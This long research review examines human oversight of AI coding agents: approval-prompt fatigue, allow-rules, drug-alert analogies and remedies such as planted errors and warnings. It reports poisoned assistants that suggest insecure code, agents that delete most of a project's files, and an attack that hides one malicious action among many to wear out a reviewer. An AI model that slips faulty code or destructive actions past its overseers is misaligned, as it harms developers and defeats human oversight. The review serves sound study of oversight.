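The largest collection of approval decisions comes from a browser game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands for 60 seconds. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduces the game as a test of whether players can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results from over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them.

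That average sits oddly with the miss rates by category:

| Category of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project | 35.0% |

For the overall miss rate to be 33.7%, nearly all the threats would have to come from the last two categories. The figure may instead be an average over plays, which would count a player who judged three commands as heavily as one who judged twenty.

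Players who caught every threat often blocked many safe commands too. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused three maintenance commands, all harmless in intent, between 43% and 59% of the time. Another 7% of players approved everything.

It is tempting to set the game's 66% beside the testers' 13.6% and conclude that one of them must be wrong. The two measure very different situations:

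| | Tester study | Browser game | Likely effect on the game's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About a third of all commands | Higher |
| Warning | None | Players knew to look for threats | Higher |
| Main job | Coding | Judging commands | Higher |
| Feedback | None from the planted command | Lost points and a brief freeze after a mistake | Higher |
| People | Hired through a vendor | Anyone interested, with repeat plays | Higher |
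| Time | No stated limit | 60 seconds | Lower |
| Difficulty | Clearly dangerous | From obvious to well hidden | Lower |

The fairest comparison is with the game's obviously destructive commands, 88% of which players caught despite the time pressure. If the testers had similar knowledge, most of them could have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for it, so difficulty would explain only a small part of their failure. But the game's players chose to take a security quiz and may have known much more.

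Players in the game missed threats more often when they were harder to spot. When the harmful part of a command appeared only in the activity log above the prompt, players missed it 53% of the time, compared with 28% for other threats of the same general kind. They were on the alert and the evidence was on the screen, but they evidently judged the command by the short line in the prompt.

The game provides little evidence about long runs of safe commands, because a third of its commands are dangerous and the chance of fifty safe ones in a row is about one in a billion. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, however many commands a player got through. scalex.dev treats the rise as a sign of fatigue but acknowledges that time pressure could be responsible. Time pressure seems much more likely in a game that lasts one minute.

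### Developers who accept insecure code

A coding assistant can also insert a fault into code that otherwise works. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three short programming tasks involving four choices that affected security. Ten developers had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had one that completed what they were typing, and ten had no AI tool. The participants did not know that the researchers had altered the tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks. Nearly all the finished programs worked.

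| Group | Insecure choices in the finished code | Insecure choices taken from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that writes code from a description | 34 of 40 (85%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Tool that completes typed code | 24 of 40 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| No AI tool | 16 of 38 (42%) | None |

Across the four choices, acceptance ranged from 70% to 90% with the first tool and from 30% to 40% with the second. Those figures overstate the harm the tools did, because developers also make insecure choices unaided. On one of the four, nine of the ten people without a tool made the insecure choice, the same number as in the group with the code-writing tool. If that choice is excluded, the rates are 83% with the code-writing tool and 25% without a tool, which is still a large effect for so small a study.

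The acceptance rate for the completion tool was lower partly because developers never received many of the bad suggestions. Most developers in that group began by searching the web, and when they pasted in a whole example, the tool had nothing to suggest. The lower rate is therefore not clear evidence of vigilance.

Security specialists did no better than the other developers. Across both tools, they made insecure choices 25 times out of 32 (78%), and the others did so 33 times out of 48 (69%). When the researchers asked afterwards, most specialists knew about the relevant dangers but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. They had checked the part that was correct, as had many of the people who missed Dissanayake's hidden defects.

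Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, also found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. But Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found hardly any harm. Their 58 students had two weeks to write a small program, with or without an assistant. The assisted group did slightly better on average, and any increase in severe bugs per line from using the assistant was at most 10%.

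The quality of the suggestions probably explains much of the disagreement. In Sandoval's study, students in the assisted group wrote 60% of their code by hand, and that part contained 63% of the bugs. The assistant's code was therefore about as good as their own, so accepting it unread would have done little extra damage. Oh and colleagues made sure their suggestions were worse than what many developers would have written.

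Acceptance rates also depend heavily on whether one counts suggestions or people. Sandoval and colleagues traced one type of bug through the work of 24 assisted students whose finished programs contained it. The assistant suggested the bug about 230 times, and the students accepted it 53 times, or 23%. But of the 22 students who were offered the bug, 20 accepted it at least once. An assistant can repeat a bad suggestion until the user accepts it, much as an agent can ask again after a refusal. Both figures come only from students who ended up with the bug, so neither applies to assisted students in general.

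Telling developers that security matters may not be enough to prevent insecure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related tasks with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. Few explicitly considered security while using Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

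## Records of how people review automated systems in practice

In the experiments on approval prompts, people lost nothing if they approved a harmful command. Usage records come from people doing their own work on files they care about, but researchers can seldom tell from the records which approvals were mistakes.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex, while accepting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would approve nearly everything too. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 harmful commands:

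| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands refused, of 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmless commands refused, of 990 | 22 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 0% |

The inattentive reviewer might refuse 30 harmless commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different tool.

If a share *p* of the commands people review are harmful, and people refuse a share *C* of the harmful commands and a share *F* of the harmless ones, then they refuse *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F* of all commands. When that total is 3%, *C* can be at most 0.03/*p*. If 10% of commands were harmful, people could be catching at most 30% of them. If 3% or fewer were harmful, people could be catching any share of them, from none to all.

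Serious harm is probably rarer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the mix in Claude Code may differ. If the rate there is similar, users could refuse every irreversible action and still approve 97% of prompts.

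Anthropic earlier reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of refusals has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who checked sensibly would also step in less as the agent improved.

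Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything it proposes. Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Nobody graded the plans or the commands, so the gap could also mean that a larger share of the plans needed changing.

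### Actions that nobody reviews

An approval rate leaves out every action that runs without a prompt. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, which lets all commands of a certain kind run without one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

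Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are of all active users, about 48% of active users had such a broad rule; if they are only of those who wrote a rule, about 24% did. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands bypass its check.

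When a rule approves commands automatically, the user has no chance to catch a bad one before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how easily a user can create such a rule. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a dense line of shell code and included an option not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. Anyone who chose that option after judging one small edit would also authorise later edits to other files.

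A run of correct output can weaken oversight even if people read approval prompts as carefully as before. After fifty harmless Python commands, a developer has a reason to write a rule that approves Python commands automatically, and the fifty-first then runs without review. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that permission systems shouldn't treat it as a settled preference.

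Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted their oversight from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

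That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor substitute for a prompt before the agent acts when the harm is instant. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but danger isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. The comparison also doesn't follow a fixed group of people. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

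Developers' own accounts are consistent with the logs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. That could be sensible if the actions were harmless, such as reading project files. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions unread more often than those who knew of none. Perhaps the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also have more approval prompts to get through.

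Finished code may get less scrutiny too. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) co-written by an AI were merged faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, and records of comments don't capture silent reading. The "AI" label does not obviously explain the difference. In the eye-tracking study of code review that Salerno and colleagues cite, developers looked longer at code labelled as a language model's work, though they did not review it more thoroughly overall.

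### Harm in flagged sessions

Approval rates don't measure what happened afterwards. To study that, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

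Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic check. The direction of this difference is consistent with Anthropic's test, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The session data also show that serious harm gets past manual approval in real work, where people have good reason to prevent it.

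The comparison can't establish which mode is safer, because it covers only flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions were flagged. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in at least 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 automatic ones. This would reverse the ranking, as would any case where automatic sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That may well be the case, since automatic sessions tend to run longer and include more actions.

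Users also chose their own mode, and anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves will do their most dangerous work under manual approval. Manual sessions would then contain more production-level harm even if people reviewed as well as the classifier. This could explain part of the gap, but it is less likely to explain all of it because the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

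It is also uncertain how much of the harm in manual sessions came from commands a person was asked to approve. If Anthropic counted sessions with a broad allow-rule as manual, some of the damaging commands may have run without an approval prompt.

### Public reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

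| Contributing cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the agent's commands | 218 | 75% |
| The model | 168 | 58% |
| The user's review | 105 | 36% |
| – The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| – The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | 11% |

A report can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. That was a reasonable decision for that task, but the protection stayed off during the next one, and the agent deleted 90% of the project.

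Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, but judging its danger from that figure requires knowing how common automatic approval is. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without approval prompts, and if that held for all these products, automatic approval would be only slightly over-represented among the reports. The two figures come from different products and periods, and sessions differ in length, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic approval is safe either.

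The study has no label for a person who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading it. Both user-side causes concern prompts that never appeared or that explained too little, so the developer whose fifty-first command had a visibly wrong path would fit neither. Few people would admit in a public complaint that they hadn't read the prompt, so such misses are probably under-reported.

Public reports also over-represent damage that people notice, because hidden damage is rarely reported. In the reports that made the timing clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately.

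### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have kept much better records of a similar problem. When a doctor enters a prescription that might be dangerous, the computer displays an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Each alert is about a specific concern, whereas an approval prompt may appear before any action. But doctors, like developers, face many interruptions, most of which turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers can later use patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate.

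*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Across them, clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that an override rate reveals little by itself. The last column is calculated from that study's results.

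| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77% | 92% | 78% |
| Risk to or from poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | 24% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 43% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 93% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their allergy overrides were usually right and their kidney overrides usually wrong. The last column counts a prescription that warranted its alert as an embedded error, which clinicians caught if they accepted the alert. Of every 100 kidney alerts, they accepted 22 and wrongly overrode about 69. Even if all 22 accepted alerts were warranted, clinicians caught only 22 of about 91 errors, or 24%. This assumes that the overrides the reviewers examined were typical.

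Poly and colleagues report that in intensive care, 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides of drug alerts were followed by definite or possible harm from the drug, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate overrides. No published record of approval prompts links individual decisions to outcomes in this way.

The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are less informative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common explanation was that they would monitor the patient. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirms that doctors who gave such reasons did what they said.

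#### Habit, overload or experience

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer of these alerts over three years overrode 70% of them on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. The prescribers who overrode most often made slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the rest, which counts against the explanation that frequent recipients had learned which alerts to ignore.

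In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. If alerts overload people, clinicians should accept a smaller share of them when they receive more. If people get used to an alert, they should accept it less often as the months pass.

The results fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder about recommended care with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

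This seems to contradict the idea that people gradually relax, but the clinicians had been dismissing other reminders for years and may have brought the habit to the new ones. Anthropic's testers similarly missed most dangerous commands even early in the session. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to a different alert, about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A clinician who has already considered a reminder and declined it has good reason to decline it again when it is repeated.

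Clinicians seem to accept a larger share of alerts when fewer are trivial. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined practices that had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the rest, five times the share in the Saudi hospital, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

Clinicians can also keep heeding alerts for years if the alerts are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

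Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the published counts imply that they accepted 96% of the others. This is the closest the records come to showing the effect of a trouble-free history, but it concerns the drug, not the reliability of the alerts. Earlier use without trouble is evidence that a patient tolerates a drug, so some of these overrides were probably correct, but it is weaker evidence about a higher dose or longer use.

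### Incidents blamed on too much reliance

Collections of AI incidents cover a wider range of work, including law and journalism. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. All three classified the same 147 entries, or 11%, as cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. In one well-known example of such reliance, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

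The 11% is a rough figure. One of the researchers labelled 100 entries without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 78. Judging by the published rates, the researcher rejected 11 of the models' 37 positive labels and found 11 cases of overreliance among the other 63 entries. If those proportions held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 positive labels would be correct, but the models would have missed about 208 other cases. The true share would then be closer to 23%. This estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers say half the sample had positive labels, which does not match the 37 out of 100 derived from the published rates.

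A larger problem is that the database contains only failures. It leaves out lawyers who checked the citations and removed the false ones, so it can't show how often people check. It also doesn't record how many correct answers the lawyers in its cases had received before the invented citations. The figures on track-worker incidents blamed on complacency had the same gap.

### Why the records leave the cause open

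In ordinary use, the possible causes of a low catch rate change together. When developers improve an agent, its correct runs get longer, its errors get rarer, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Each of these causes would produce a fall in refusals from 7% to 3%, and so would careful users working with a better agent.

More detailed logs could show whether the same user answers prompts faster after a long clean run than after a short one, for commands of similar length and risk. Faster answers would suggest that the user was reading less, not just applying a stricter criterion, but they would not show that the user had missed anything. Showing that requires planting errors in real work, as employers do when they send imitation phishing emails. A software company could replace the text of an occasional approval prompt, as Anthropic did for its paid testers, and randomly vary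 how many safe prompts came first.

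## Experiments on ways to keep reviewers checking

A company that plants errors in real work can also use them to compare remedies. It gives a remedy to a random half of its reviewers and compares how many planted errors each half catches. This works even if the company doesn't know why people miss errors. It should also measure false alarms and review time.

### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

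The simplest remedy is a sentence telling people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. Participants, none of them medical experts, sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by their more common cell colour, while an imaginary AI recommended an answer. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples, and its ten mistakes were all on the same type of sample.

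| Participants and warning | AI mistakes avoided, with warning | AI mistakes avoided, no warning | Same mistake avoided, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 87% | 71% | Not tested |
| 198 people online, told that AI is not infallible | 83% | 70% | Not tested |
| 243 people online, same general warning | 68% | 65% | 96% |

The last experiment is the most informative because some participants worked without the AI. They almost never made the mistake, so the AI's advice caused nearly all of the mistakes in the other groups. The warning recovered only 3 of the 31 percentage points lost. Combining the two experiments that used the general warning gives an improvement of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7.

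Another 52 students in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and they avoided 80% of the mistakes. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between these students and those told "20% wrong" was not statistically significant.

Students who received no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its mistakes most often, so knowing how often an AI is wrong evidently does not tell people which recommendations to doubt. These students also followed more mistakes in the second half of the assisted samples than in the first, while students told "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as at the start.

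The warnings did almost no harm here, since people who read them performed just as well when the AI was right. But anyone could check these samples by looking at them. On a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject good advice they cannot verify. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Each experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, so participants had little time to get used to a warning. The students in Skitka's study saw "Verify" beside every instruction from their aid, and the reminder had no detectable effect.

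### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing, with 199 crowd workers in the main analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested replacements and explained them.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to reveal the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forms of forcing worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

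| Participants who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 points that people lost when the AI was wrong. It also seems to have lowered scores by about 5 points when the AI was right, which is why the overall scores are nearly equal. That drop is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing looks much less attractive with a reliable system. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, and the same percentages, people would make about 13 additional mistakes on good suggestions for each additional bad one they corrected. That could still be worthwhile if a bad suggestion can erase a week's work.

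People found the forcing designs more complex. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses an interface by user ratings may choose one that lets more errors through.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Recording an answer first did not help the doctors and students in the heart-sound trial. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study of psychiatric-risk decisions in which three forcing methods failed. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

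*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closest to testing how people review an agent's plan. Its 214 participants, recruited online, reviewed five pieces of AI writing together with the plan behind each one. Three of the plans contained planted errors, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one step, a second had to imagine a key step failing, a third had to do both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". None of the first three groups differed significantly from the fourth in how often they accepted faulty work.

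This result is hard to interpret because the study's two analyses contradict each other. In the raw data, people who identified an assumption judged the work most accurately. After adjustment for individual differences, the order of all four groups reversed, putting these people last. The faulty plans also appear easier to judge than the sound ones in the adjusted analysis, again the opposite of the raw data. The statistical model may have counted correct judgements as incorrect, in which case its result would favour the assumptions question.

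Another weakness of this remedy is that participants could answer the assumptions question about any one step, so someone could think hard about a sound step and never consider the faulty one.

### Explanations and alternative answers

An explanation can help a reviewer by making the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, if a note says that a deletion extends one folder above the project, the developer can quickly compare it with the path. A note that the command "removes unneeded files" would not make checking easier, because the developer would still have to work out which files it deletes.

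The explanations in the meal experiment listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave figures for the suggested replacements. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so the figures could all look sensible even though the list left out the important ingredient. People who saw the explanations from the start followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the same suggestions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations increased reliance.

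Other research supports that concern. *Who Does What?* cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. If some explanations make checking easier and others only sound convincing, one would expect an average effect near zero.

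Showing people an alternative answer might give them a reason to compare the two. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with members of the public recruited online. When a language model's confidence on a question was low, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%.

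Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people did no worse on the model's errors than they had alone. The second answer did little to help them find those errors, partly because they focused on the first answer even when the second was correct.

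Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference to detecting deception. Splitting up a review can remove the question the reviewer was supposed to answer. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

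### Accountability and pay

Accountability gives reviewers a stronger reason to catch errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A similar instruction made no significant difference to Mosier's airline pilots, perhaps because professionals already feel responsible for their work.

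Whether people accept an AI's suggestions depends partly on which decisions they have to justify. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because they fear blame for contradicting it, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study described. An employer who investigates every overruled recommendation but no accepted ones will encourage acceptance. Requiring a correction with each rejection had a similar effect on Beck's crowd workers.

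Paying for accuracy has not been a dependable substitute. Beck's small bonus had no consistent effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. In one experiment with 853 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. "I don't know" is often a reviewer's most useful response, since a doubtful command can then go to someone better qualified.

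### Practice with a system that fails

Training can let people see an aid fail before they depend on it. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid occasionally fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its diagnoses. People who check more evidence do not necessarily catch more errors, and the experiment was too small to measure precisely any change in the share of errors caught.

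Showing reviewers an AI's failures during training may keep them checking by teaching them what a failure looks like, as well as by lowering their trust. The two effects have different consequences. In Nourani's study, students who saw a tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated its strengths. Vicente and Matute likewise warn that an early failure can make people too reluctant to use an AI. The programmers in Dissanayake's study may have learned where to look, since their checks became better targeted after they saw their first results.

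### Planted errors

Planting errors in ordinary work continues the training indefinitely. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener inspects the bag as usual and then learns whether they caught the planted threat. Many countries require the system (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). It shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures each person's catch rate.

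Making errors noticeably more common takes many planted errors. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, adding 20 planted ones per 1,000 raises prevalence to about 2%, a level at which Fleck and Mitroff's participants still missed 31% of the tools. Reaching 10%, where they missed 19%, would take about 110. Reviewing those would take about half an hour at 16 seconds each, the median time for the shortest prompts in Hossain's study. Reviewers would probably also refuse more harmless commands, as Buser's screeners flagged more harmless bags when threats were common.

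Feedback may be the more valuable part of planting errors. In ordinary work, reviewers hear mostly about their false alarms, and Lyu's experiments suggest this makes people less willing to flag anything. With planted errors, they also hear about their misses.

The best experimental support comes from simulated baggage searches that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Slowing people down did not help, but short bursts of searches with many weapons and full feedback did. Afterwards, people remained more willing to report weapons when weapons were rare and they got no feedback. A company might therefore get more from a short practice session full of errors than from the same number of planted errors spread evenly over a week.

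Nobody appears to have run an equally clear test of threat image projection itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that it should improve detection, citing research on prevalence and feedback, but they did not compare screeners with and without the system. The closest evidence from ordinary work comes from imitation phishing emails. In a large trial, the training attached to those emails had only a small effect.

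#### Learning to recognise the plants

Reviewers may get better at spotting planted threats without getting better at spotting real ones. Airport screeners under European Union rules have a reason to do this, because those who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate how realistic 600 of the plants from one airport were. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for threats inside a bag.

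Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the plants. If they caught every unrealistic one, they missed about 18% of the realistic ones, compared with 12% overall. This is probably close to the worst case, because the raters knew that every picture contained a plant, had learned what flaws to look for and could take their time, while a screener at work has only seconds. The study did not test whether screeners search for flaws instead of weapons, although Riz à Porta and colleagues regard that as a risk.

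Even with perfectly realistic plants, screeners could raise their score by flagging more bags, because the score leaves out false alarms.

### Sending people fewer decisions

A company can let software settle most requests instead of trying to keep reviewers alert through hundreds of them. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, because the person tires and misses harmful actions they would otherwise have caught.

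The argument holds under certain conditions. If *D* harmful actions reach a reviewer who catches a share *r* of them, the reviewer stops *D* × *r*. Sending the reviewer more actions can raise *D* but lower *r*, and if *r* falls by a larger factor than *D* rises, the reviewer stops fewer harmful actions.

Suppose 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful. An automated check sends a person the 100 most suspicious, including 9 of the harmful ones, and the person catches half of those, or 4.5 on average. A person who receives all 1,000 must catch at least 45% of the harmful ones to do as well, so even slight fatigue cancels the benefit of sending everything. But if the check had included only 4 of the harmful actions in its 100, sending everything would be better unless the person's catch rate fell below 20%. The case for sending fewer actions therefore depends on how well the check selects them.

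Turan tested the idea on 125 coding-agent actions. A language model and some fixed rules scored each action's risk, and a simulated reviewer judged the actions sent on for approval. The reviewer caught everything at first, but after a set number of requests, its catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further request until it reached 20%.

| Requests before the simulated reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Harmful actions missed at that share | Harmful actions missed if all are sent |
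|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No person reviewed anything in this experiment. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers and measured how often they disagreed about which actions were risky. By Turan's own labels, about two thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, so the safest shares in the table are weak evidence about ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless.

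The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. If the software forwards 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 of them produce 44 requests. That is 19 more than the reviewer's assumed capacity of 25, so the catch rate drops by 38 points. At that point, the attack reportedly succeeds 40% of the time. This result follows almost directly from the assumed rate of fatigue, and Turan acknowledges that only a study of real people could establish that rate.

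Evidence from people on whether fewer prompts help is suggestive but mixed. Clinicians in Ancker's study accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them per visit. In Yan's experiment, however, people who saw 10 prompts caught no more overreach than people who saw 18.

### Whether automated reviewers have the same weakness

Handing decisions to software helps only if the software keeps checking. Language models do not tire as people do, and the classifier that stopped 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test did equally well early and late in a session. But recent experiments show that language models also skip checks they can perform.

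Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied eleven configurations of language models from four vendors. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, with notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes wrongly listed a safety check as present, and others wrongly listed one as missing.

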